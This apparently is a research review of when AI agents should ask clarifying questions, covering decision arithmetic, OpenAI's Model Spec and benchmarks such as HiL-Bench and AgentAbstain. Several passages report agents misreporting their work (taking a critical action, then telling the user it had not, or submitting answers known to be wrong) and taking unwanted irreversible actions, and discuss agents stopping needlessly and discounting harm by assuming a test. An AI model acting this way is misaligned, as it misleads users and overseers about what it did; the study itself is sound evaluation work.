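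These results rest on the generous assumptions that the controller knows p and α for every task and that whatever a search finds is correct. A search can return a wrong answer, as when an agent relies on last year's sales report, which may be a poor guide to this year's sales. Searching is then worth less than in the model, so the agent should ask sooner.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Language models often estimate such probabilities badly. Suppose asking about quarters carries a penalty of 10 and the true probability of fiscal quarters is 0.6, but the agent estimates it at 0.95. The agent values the question at only 4, so it guesses and gives up a net gain of 22. Underconfidence does less damage in this example. If the agent estimates 0.6 when the true probability is 0.95, it asks a question worth 4 and incurs the penalty of 10, for a net loss of 6.

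However, the agent does not need an exact probability. At a cost of 10, it should ask whenever the probability is below 0.875, so it still makes the right choice if it estimates 0.7 when the true value is 0.6. Researchers are also working on better ways to measure a model's uncertainty. According to Wang and colleagues, some of these methods separate uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. This is useful because the manager can say which quarters the report needs but can't tell the agent whether it has added up the orders correctly.

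A worse case is an agent that never notices the second reading. It gives calendar quarters no probability, so the calculation comes out at zero. Refining the formula will not prompt a question, because the formula compares only options the agent has already thought of.

The user may not know the answer either. If the manager picks the right quarters 80 percent of the time, the report is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 after the question, so asking gains 16 instead of 32. If the manager is right only 60 percent of the time, asking gains nothing, since the agent can do as well alone. The agent may do better to ask "Who is the report for?", which the manager can almost certainly answer, and the reply may settle the quarters. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) give a similar example in *When to Ask a Question*. Users may respond poorly when asked whether an email should be polite, but they can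 say whether it should begin with a greeting or go straight to the subject.

Questions also take up people's limited attention, so c is not fixed. Wang and colleagues report that if staff are scarce, OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can adjust when its customer-service agents pass a case to a human. Employees at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have built tools to sort the competing requests from their agents.

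Repeated requests can also make the user's answers less useful. If the user approves a share h of requests without reading them, a confirmation request catches only the remaining share of unwanted steps, and the agent should ask only when (1 − h)(1 − p)L exceeds c. The email to customers had an expected loss of 100. If the manager approves nine requests in ten without reading them, asking reduces that loss by only 10, which equals c. A trivial request therefore does harm beyond the seconds it takes, because it helps teach the user to click "yes" before an important request arrives. How people behave when an agent keeps asking for approval is an empirical question that records of real use can help answer.

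### Whose preferences a guess favours

So far the calculations have treated the manager as a single person with a single set of probabilities. A company that runs an assistant for millions of people has to choose a policy for all of them, and the best guess for the average user may be repeatedly wrong for the same people. Park and colleagues begin with a request for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree. The user hasn't specified the kind of tree or the robot's colour, and probably doesn't care enough to do so. The system fills in these details from what people usually want, which saves effort but makes its output favour majority tastes.

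In their model, each user has a set of yes-or-no preferences. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, and each of a user's preferences has a small probability of differing from the group's. The system knows how large the groups are but not which one a user belongs to. It can ask about some preferences and then guess the rest. The user's benefit is the number of preferences, minus the number of questions, minus the number of wrong guesses, so a question reduces the benefit as much as a wrong guess does.

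A system that maximises average benefit can serve a minority of users badly. Suppose each user has ten preferences, each with a 10 percent chance of differing from their group's, and 85 percent of users belong to the majority group. If the system never asks, it guesses the majority taste throughout. Majority users then get an average benefit of 9 and minority users get 1, for an overall average of 7.8. If the system asks one question, it can usually identify the user's group, and users in both groups get 7.38 on average. The minority's average rises from 1 to 7.38, but the overall average falls, so a system designed to maximise the overall average would not ask.

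If the majority makes up 70 percent instead, the average without a question is only 6.6, and asking the single question raises it. When the majority is below about 80 percent, both the average user and the minority user do better if the system asks. Above that, the designer has to decide how much inequality to accept. Park and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, the more a designer wants to avoid inequality, the more the system should ask. They add that asking makes the output more varied across users.

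The model is deliberately simple. Real tastes don't divide into two opposite camps, and getting a robot's colour wrong matters less than choosing the wrong hotel. But the model shows a drawback of guessing that the calculation for a single manager cannot show. If most companies use calendar quarters, an assistant that always assumes the most common meaning will keep getting the quarters wrong for companies whose financial year begins in February. Each guess is reasonable on its own, but the same customers have to correct the assistant every time.

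### The rules that developers write

The written guidance that AI developers give their models on asking questions contains no formulas. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in the first version of the spec, which include "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and being as helpful as possible "without overstepping." Neither phrase helps a model decide when a question is necessary.

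The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes closer to a rule. In one of its examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask where appropriate. This is value-of-information reasoning without the numbers, because a guess matters to the extent that the right action depends on it. OpenAI also calls for extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, where L is large.

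OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Much of the new guidance consists of examples, most of which fit the confirmation rule well.

Some developers' rules concern the limits within which an agent may act alone, which OpenAI calls its scope of autonomy. In the London trip example, the agent must stay within the budget and deadline that the user has approved, even if exceeding them would benefit the user, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report. One approval at the start covers the flights, the hotel and the transfers, so the user answers one request instead of several. The agent can be nearly certain that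 the user wants each booking within these limits, but not a step outside them, however good that step looks to the agent.

Permission to act alone can also end in the middle of a task. A user may let the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the agent must still stop if the bank details look suspicious. Money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, and the user gave the permission with ordinary invoices in mind. In another example Clubic describes, a user wants the agent to get an airline's $150 change fee waived by any means, and the agent learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. OpenAI wants the agent to admit that it has failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay, rather than invent a death in the family.

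OpenAI also wants its models to leave out questions that serve no purpose. In one example, a user has told ChatGPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask once and place the order if the user confirms. If the same user wants cupcakes for a child's class, the model should not ask. The standing instruction makes it less likely that the user really wants the lava cake, but it has little bearing on cupcakes for a class.

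A model can also sometimes rely on what it remembers about the user instead of asking a question. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may use an earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. As in the sales report example, the model states its assumption, which suits this case because a comparison of job offers is easy to redo.

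According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI also wants the model to cover every reading of an ambiguous request where it can. The sales agent could put both sets of quarters in the report. If the longer report is worth 90 whichever set the manager needs, it is better than a guess worth 68, and better than asking whenever asking would reduce the value by more than 10. An agent can't cover both readings of "clean up my desktop".

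AI companies often test their models in simulated settings, so an agent might underestimate L by allowing for the chance that its task is a test. If it put the chance that the customers on its mailing list were fictional at 50%, it could halve the expected harm of an unwanted email and decide not to ask. OpenAI therefore requires its models to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. The same revision of OpenAI's rules also lets users override the general principle on controlling side effects, which they could not do before. thezvi regrets this change, but adds that, according to Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

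The sharpest criticism of the new examples is that they are too easy. As thezvi points out, several considerations often lead to the same answer, so a model learns little about difficult cases. In one example, a user wants chicken pad thai for under $20 and tells the model to just place the order, but an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before adding a note about the allergy. It marks two responses as wrong: ordering without mentioning the allergy, and adding the note without asking, which would share private health information. An allergic reaction is so serious that asking is better under almost any estimate of the probabilities. A model would learn more from a case such as the sales report at a probability of 0.9, where asking has a value of 8 and a drawback of about the same size.

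Anthropic guides Claude with a set of written principles it calls a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes OpenAI's revised guidelines as echoing that approach, but thezvi thinks the two companies have, if anything, moved further apart. OpenAI still writes rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. A limit such as $5,000 per invoice lets a user predict when the agent will stop and ask. A model that relies more on its own judgment can weigh the particular case, as the decision rule requires, but the user will find it harder to predict when it will ask.

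## Tests of whether models ask, using simulated users

The rules for when to ask work only if the agent has noticed that something is missing. To test whether models notice, researchers take a task with a known solution, remove something the solution depends on or make it vague, and record what the model does. In most of these tests, a simulated user has the missing facts, so researchers can run thousands of tasks and know which question would have helped in each one.

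### Noticing a gap and asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* compared two instructions, without a simulated user. It gave the same questions to ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, and told them either to answer directly or to judge whether the question was ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. GPT-4o recognised 80 percent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when told to answer, it asked for clarification on only 0.5 percent of them. GPT-4.1 recognised 76 percent and asked for clarification on 0.3 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9 percent of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked on 5.4 percent of the clear ones.

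The models rarely asked partly because they were instructed to answer. They were also worse at recognizing ambiguity than it sounds, because GPT-4o also called 62 percent of the clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 did only a little better, at 52 percent. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification every time it saw an ambiguity, it would have done so on roughly 725 of the 1,000 questions, and more than a third of those requests would have been unnecessary.

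Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent, and the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o recognised fell from 80 to 62 percent. A passage that answers one reading of a question can make the question look settled, which is a risk for any agent that searches files before deciding whether to ask.

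A model that detects that information is missing still has to work out what to ask. QuestBench, which Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang published in 2025, measures this with problems that each lack one fact. The rules of the problem determine which fact is missing, so nobody has to judge whether a question was good. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems that lack up to four facts. In an arithmetic example from Huang and colleagues' summary of the study, the answer is 3C − F − 25, and the model is given neither C nor F. It can ask for one value at a time, and a program supplies it.

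On logic puzzles of this kind, models mistook only 0.6 percent of the incomplete puzzles for complete ones. But when a puzzle lacked two facts, they underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Choosing which facts to ask for was harder still, and no model chose exactly the right set in more than 40 percent of puzzles with two missing facts, or 20 percent with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. They could solve the puzzles once they had the missing values, so the difficulty was in choosing what to ask.

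Huang and colleagues found the same split in the models' reasoning traces. Some models asked a useless first question and then a useful second one. Mentions of the particular missing facts predicted this recovery, but general remarks that information was missing barely did. An agent that writes "the request is underspecified" may therefore be no more likely to ask a useful question, such as one about fiscal quarters.

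For 12 of 14 models, runs with a bad first question but a good second one ended with enough information nearly as often as runs that began well, within five percentage points. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and success rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing. In medical problems built from diagnostic guidelines, the order of the questions also mattered, because the answer to one question determines which test to ask about next. Models that collected every necessary fact but in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often.

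Scoring only the final answer would have hidden much of this. On MediQ, an older set of medical cases, a medium-sized model got 60 to 70 percent right from the incomplete description alone. Huang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether a model had collected enough facts to settle the answer, whatever answer it gave.

### Gaps that surface during the work

An agent often cannot see the gaps in a request when it first reads it. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a test around this difficulty by planting 1,131 gaps in 300 tasks. Half the tasks are changes to real software projects, and half are database questions that the agent answers by writing a query. Some gaps are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Others are ambiguities, such as "early days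 of the platform", or contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

The agent usually has to start work before it can find the gaps in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but 11 percent when it had only the text of the tasks.

The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human. Another language model answers these calls by comparing the question with a list of the planted gaps. It returns the missing fact if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

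The test's score, Ask-F1, combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has four gaps, and an agent asks five questions, three of which resolve three different gaps. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.60, its recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't score well just by asking a lot of questions. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five has a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.80. The ordinary average of those is 0.44, but the agent's Ask-F1 is only 0.145.

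The table shows the results for four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved (recall) | Questions on target (precision) | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
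| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

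The GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one per database task, though each task had about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two thirds of them did not address a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions per task on both software and databases, but a much smaller share of its software questions addressed a gap. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap in a software task with a plausible default without recognising it as a gap. In a database task, a gap such as a company's private definition of a "quick" pit stop is easier to recognise.

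An agent must resolve every gap to pass a task, so its pass rate can fall by more than the share of gaps it misses. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, and its pass rate fell from 90.7 percent to 39.3 percent. That is about what one would expect. If an agent resolves each of four gaps with probability 0.61, independently of the others, it resolves all four in 0.61⁴ = 14 percent of attempts, and does so at least once in three attempts 36 percent of the time.

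Some failures came after the agent had noticed the problem. The researchers classified 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks as pursuing the wrong aim or inventing missing details, even though it could ask for clarification. In eight of those, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

### What an answer is worth later in the job

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, open with a case much like the sales manager's, in which an agent spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of such a delay, they removed a piece of information from the request and, rather than letting the agent decide whether to ask, supplied it in a message at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the usual length of a fully informed run. For comparison, they also ran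 each task with the information present from the start and with it missing throughout. They tested four models on 84 incomplete tasks, in more than 6,000 runs.

The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks of 6 to 20 actions each. A missing goal means the request doesn't specify what to deliver, such as the file format, and a missing input means it doesn't specify which data to use. The figures are the proportion of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

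| Missing | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound on the value of late information:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value of having the information from the start, V(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work that depended on the information and that the agent has already committed. For the goal, V(0) is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If the agent has already committed half of the work on a guess about the goal, the answer can add at most 0.20, and it may add less because the agent also has to sort out what it has already done.

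The formula works only if C is a share of the whole job, but the paper defines it as a share of the actions taken so far. Under that definition, if the first action depended on the goal, C would equal 1 and the answer would be worthless. The bound also assumes that the agent cannot undo committed work. An agent can't undo an email to customers, but it can usually revise a draft or a program. On the software tasks in the same experiment, agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through the run succeeded in 71 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for those that never learned it.

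Gulati and colleagues conclude that the agent must learn the goal within the first 10 percent of a run, but that learning an input still helps until about halfway. On these short tasks, their figures support the first claim better than the second. Knowing the input from the start raised success by 0.24, but supplying it at 30 or 50 percent raised it by only 0.03, about one success among the 28 combinations of task and model. The decline was more gradual on the software tasks, where supplying the input at 30 percent still raised success from 0.63 to 0.92.

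The paper's detailed results don't support the stronger claim in its abstract, that information after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never getting it. On the software tasks, every kind of information helped even at 90 percent. The table shows a shortfall for a missing input at 90 percent, 0.25 against 0.33, but the difference is about two successes. An agent that realises late that it has guessed should still ask, at least while it can revise the work.

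### Half of all sessions

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask questions. Each model worked through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came late, on average 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude.

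The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", although every one of these tasks had something missing. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the model to use the question tool to get it. GPT-5.2 asked no questions in 48 sessions where a question would have produced the missing fact.

Failing to ask was sometimes harmless, because an agent can complete some of the tasks without the missing information. The seven office tasks in this experiment came from a set of 30, and the researchers put five of the 30 in this harmless group. If the sessions had the same mix, about 83 in 100 called for a question, so asking in 52 was not enough.

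GPT-5.2's repeated questions are better evidence for the label. It asked 89 questions across the 52 sessions where it asked any, and the simulated user's first reply already contained all the missing information, so up to 37 of the questions were unnecessary. Claude never asked more than once in a session.

Claude also completed 11 percent of the tasks, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.2, and Gulati and colleagues suggest that its questions may have been better. But better questions couldn't have drawn out better information, because the simulated user returned the same missing facts whatever the model asked. The tasks were also so hard that agents with full instructions succeeded in less than 30 percent of cases even with three attempts, so asking could make little difference.

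To catch needless questions, a test has to include requests that need no clarification. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 tasks, each in two versions, one complete and one with a single defect, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. A model gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the complete version and stops on the defective one. It can stop by asking or by refusing, so the score doesn't measure asking alone.

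The 17 models averaged 81 percent on the complete versions and 59 percent on the defective ones. On average, they stopped needlessly on fewer than a fifth of the complete tasks, since some of the failures there were botched attempts. More often, they went ahead when they should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that scored higher on the defective versions (79 percent) than on the complete ones (76.5 percent). Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right, at 59.5 percent.

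An agent also has to stop before it takes the critical action. In 115 runs, an agent took that action and then told the user that it had not. Several models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

### Models released since summer 2026

Newer models score far above the April 2026 results on HiL-Bench. In early December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT 6 Astra had 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.00. The score column has no label, but it most likely gives the percentage of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts. The new scores are comparable only with each other, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33 on this list but had 24 in the original paper for the two kinds of task combined. Within the list, Muse Wonder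 1.0 scores about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 and eight times as high as GPT 5.4.

The researchers kept only tasks that their reference models almost never passed without the missing facts, so a model that passes nearly 80 percent of them is probably finding and asking about most of the gaps. It is harder to rule out that some of the answers were in its training data, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent addition to the list, scored 50.33, below Gemini 4 Argon's 62.00.

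In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the newest models' caution depends on what their tools return. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match the name. When the agent's search tool showed one reservation and a count of two, 23 of 36 earlier models went ahead in more than half of their runs. When it listed both reservations, only six did.

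Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never cancelled a reservation in either condition. When told only how many reservations matched, they looked up the second record and then held off. But when the search returned the first match with no sign of another, each model cancelled it at least 93 percent of the time. This doesn't suggest poor judgment, because the models saw what they would have seen if only one reservation existed.

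A note saying that other reservations might also match made the new models cautious again, and they cancelled in less than 15 percent of runs. They were just as cautious when there was only one reservation, because the note didn't show whether other matches existed. It therefore prevented wrong cancellations but also held up correct ones. A search tool that reports the number of matches avoids both problems.

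### Why the tests disagree

In HiL-Bench the GPT models ask too little, whereas in Gulati and colleagues' sessions a GPT model asks the most and a Gemini model never asks. Different model versions partly explain this, since the two tests had no model in common. But HiL-Bench and AgentAbstain both tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ranked them in opposite order. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Gemini resolved 59 percent of the gaps and GPT-5.4 resolved 23 percent. On AgentAbstain's ambiguous requests, GPT-5.4 stopped in 67 percent of the cases whose complete version it had handled correctly, and Gemini stopped in about a third.

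One cause is that Gulati and colleagues count sessions with at least one question, while HiL-Bench counts gaps. An agent that asked one good question in every database task would have a 100% asking rate by the first method, but on HiL-Bench it would resolve about a quarter of the gaps and pass almost no tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, which averages one question per task, could therefore seem to ask often or rarely depending on the method.

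The instructions differed too. *Knowing but Not Showing* instructed its models to answer. HiL-Bench's instructions, according to Scale Labs, state that a knowledgeable person is available and that the agent should ask about anything it cannot find out. Gulati and colleagues' prompt came close to stating that something was missing. How often a model asks under one of these instructions is weak evidence of how often it would ask under another, and even weaker evidence for a product whose hidden instructions may encourage or discourage questions.

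The tests also differ in where the gap appears. The ambiguity in "Who played Annie?" is in the question itself. On HiL-Bench, an agent may have to read a database's documentation first, so it can fail because it explored too little or because it misread what it found. Where the gap appears can have a large effect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the same three models went from never acting to nearly always acting when the search tool left out a count. A single ranking of models by willingness to ask would average over these differences, so the HiL-Bench database results are more relevant to someone choosing a model to query databases.

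### What a simulated user leaves out

The simulated users in these tests almost always know the answer. HiL-Bench requires this, because a person must write down one exact resolution for each gap in advance. Real users may not know the answer, and then a good question can fail. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode to a set of retail tasks. In two thirds of the tasks, the simulated user knew only the name and postcode, which matched both accounts. Two of the newest models changed an account 14 times after questioning whether it was the right one. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not identify the account, and none followed an answer that did.

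Simulated users also reply in ways that people don't. HiL-Bench's user rejects broad questions such as "Can you tell me more about the requirements?" and, if one message asks about two gaps, resolves only one of them. A colleague would probably answer both and might volunteer a third fact. Combining questions would save a real person time, but it gains the agent nothing in HiL-Bench. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, the simulated user gives all the missing information in response to any question, so skill in wording questions hardly matters, unlike in HiL-Bench.

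A simulated user also doesn't get tired or annoyed. Ask-F1 penalises poorly targeted questions, but it doesn't penalise an agent for asking four well-targeted questions at four different moments, even though they would interrupt a manager four times. Huang and colleagues likewise treat all questions as equally burdensome, though they point out that in medicine one fact may take a moment to get and another may require an invasive test. Because a simulated user can't develop the habit of approving requests without reading them, these tests cannot show whether an agent's early questions worsen the answers to its later ones.

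The gaps planted in HiL-Bench make it easier than usual to decide whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues accept a gap only if it prevents a correct solution and the agent could not realistically guess the answer. They reject gaps with a conventional default, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced programmer would guess it. These criteria make the scoring reliable, but they also ensure that the value of information is always high, so an agent that finds such a gap should simply ask. The criteria exclude the hard cases, where a guess is probably right and a mistake would do little harm. HiL-Bench is therefore a good test of whether an agent detects important gaps, but a poor test of whether it recognizes gaps too small to mention.

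Gaps are also far more common in these tests than an agent could assume elsewhere. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three, so a model that learned to expect three or four gaps in any request would do well on the test but frustrate a user whose requests are mostly complete. AgentAbstain makes half of its tasks defective, which suits a fair comparison but isn't an estimate of how often ordinary tasks are defective. Only trials with real users and records of real use can show how often requests lack something important and how people respond when an assistant asks about it.

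## Ways of getting models to ask better questions

A model may rarely ask questions because its training discouraged them. Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible replies to a message and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues argued in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that this procedure favours answering at once, because raters usually judge only the next reply, not the conversation that would follow.

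### Why a question earns nothing

A model trained on ratings of single replies learns to guess rather than ask, because raters can approve a finished sales table but see a question like "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" as a reply that hasn't done the job. In the earlier example, a guess was worth 68 on average. The question is worth nothing on its own, but one turn later it leads to a report worth 100, or 90 after subtracting 10 for interrupting the manager.

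Ordinary training teaches a model to give the reply *a* that maximises U(θ, q, a), where U is usefulness, θ is what the user really wants and q is the request. The user cares about U(θ, q, a, o, a′), which also includes the user's answer *o* and the model's next reply *a′*. The benefit of a question comes entirely from *a′*, which the first formula leaves out.

The raters also didn't write the request, so they have to guess what its author wanted. A rater who assumes the author meant fiscal quarters will find nothing wrong with a table that uses them.

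Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly answered directly even when a request lacked essential information. A language model sorted 600 real requests and classified more than 23 percent as lacking such information, including one for parking "near 72nd St". These findings fit the argument about ratings but don't prove it, since GPT-4 could have picked up the habit at another stage of its training.

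Both proposed remedies changed the model's instructions rather than the model itself. One added a standing instruction to clarify when appropriate, and the other used past conversations to learn which instruction to add at each turn. In tests with simulated users, both improved results on incomplete requests and made little difference on complete ones.

### Working out what an answer would change

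An assistant can also do the value-of-information calculation afresh for each request, with no training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR in which a language model supplies all the estimates. At each turn, REVOIR goes through four steps:

1. It lists several things the user might mean, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
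2. It drafts an answer or plan and scores it against every reading, which gives the expected value of acting now.
3. It drafts several questions and imagines how a user with a given reading would reply. After each imagined reply it revises the weights and scores the action it would then take.
4. It subtracts a charge for the user's effort, and asks only if the best question still beats acting.

If every reading leads to the same sales table, the third step finds no improvement and the agent doesn't ask. Messages within a word limit carry no penalty. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises steadily with length until it equals the value of a perfect answer at twice the limit. If the user's limit is 50 words, a question that needs a 75-word reply incurs a penalty of half the value of a perfect answer.

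Many other methods pick the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. These methods can pick the wrong question. The sales agent was 60 percent sure that the manager wanted fiscal quarters (0.97 bits) and had no idea whether the manager preferred dollars or thousands of dollars (1 bit). These methods would therefore ask about dollars, which improves the report by 1 on average, instead of quarters, which improves it by 32.

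Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave answers of about the same quality as two alternatives, a version of REVOIR that used information gain and a rule that kept asking until uncertainty fell below a threshold. The alternatives asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR.

The other test was a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooked for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had descriptions of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without those descriptions, it satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but with one eleventh of the questions.

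REVOIR also adapted when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. In a test with a small Llama model, it asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections overall, while the other methods needed more. More reasoning did not have this effect. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at any reasoning setting above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

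REVOIR looks only one question ahead. This is one turn further than single-turn ratings, but it still misses how a question helps in later turns. For example, "Who is the report for?" may be useful mainly because the answer shows what to ask next, and REVOIR doesn't count that benefit.

*CLAIM* (2026) finds ambiguity through disagreement between models. Several models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. It then tries candidate questions on a simulated user, has the models answer again, and keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. Suppose four models answer "Who played Annie?" and two name the actress from 1982, one the actress from 1999, and one the actress from 2014. The entropy is 1.5 bits, and a question about the year could bring it to zero. But if all four models assume the 1982 film, the entropy is already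 zero, so the method misses the ambiguity. *CLAIM* uses the chosen questions as training data, so a model can learn from the procedure instead of repeating it for every request.

### Asking the model what it is unsure of

All this sampling is slow for an agent that may take dozens of steps, so Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to get the same decision from a single prompt. A single confidence score doesn't show why an agent is unsure. A shopping agent may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts or because the user didn't mention a size, and it needs to ask the user only about the missing size.

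The prompt makes the agent give two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty runs from 0, for a request with exactly one correct interpretation, to 1, for a request that lacks critical details. Action confidence is the agent's belief that its next step will help. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. The agent has to give its request uncertainty before choosing an action, so that it can't commit to a guess and then defend it.

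Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing details. The F1 score was based on whether the agent asked questions on the incomplete tasks and not on the complete ones. Using the split instead of a single confidence score raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks.

These gains are large, but the starting scores were low. Because half the tasks were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The new prompt did worse than that on shopping tasks and only just matched it on household tasks. GPT-5.1 asked on only a tenth of the incomplete shopping tasks, and nearly three quarters of the tasks where it asked were complete.

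The prompt also lowered average success across all the tests, including some with no planted gaps, from 28.6 percent with a single score to 27.0 percent with two. In runs that failed only under the new prompt, Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next. He concludes that models should learn the distinction in training.

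### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (2025) addresses the single-turn problem directly, by scoring a reply on what happens after it. A simulation takes the conversation so far, adds a candidate reply and plays out possible continuations with a simulated user. A scoring function then rates each complete conversation against the user's goal. The reply's reward is the average:

reward(m) = average of R(t | g) over the simulated continuations

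Here m is the candidate reply, t is a whole conversation that contains it, g is the user's goal and R is the score. Training steers the model towards replies with higher average scores. A question about quarters now gets credit for the correct report that follows in a later turn.

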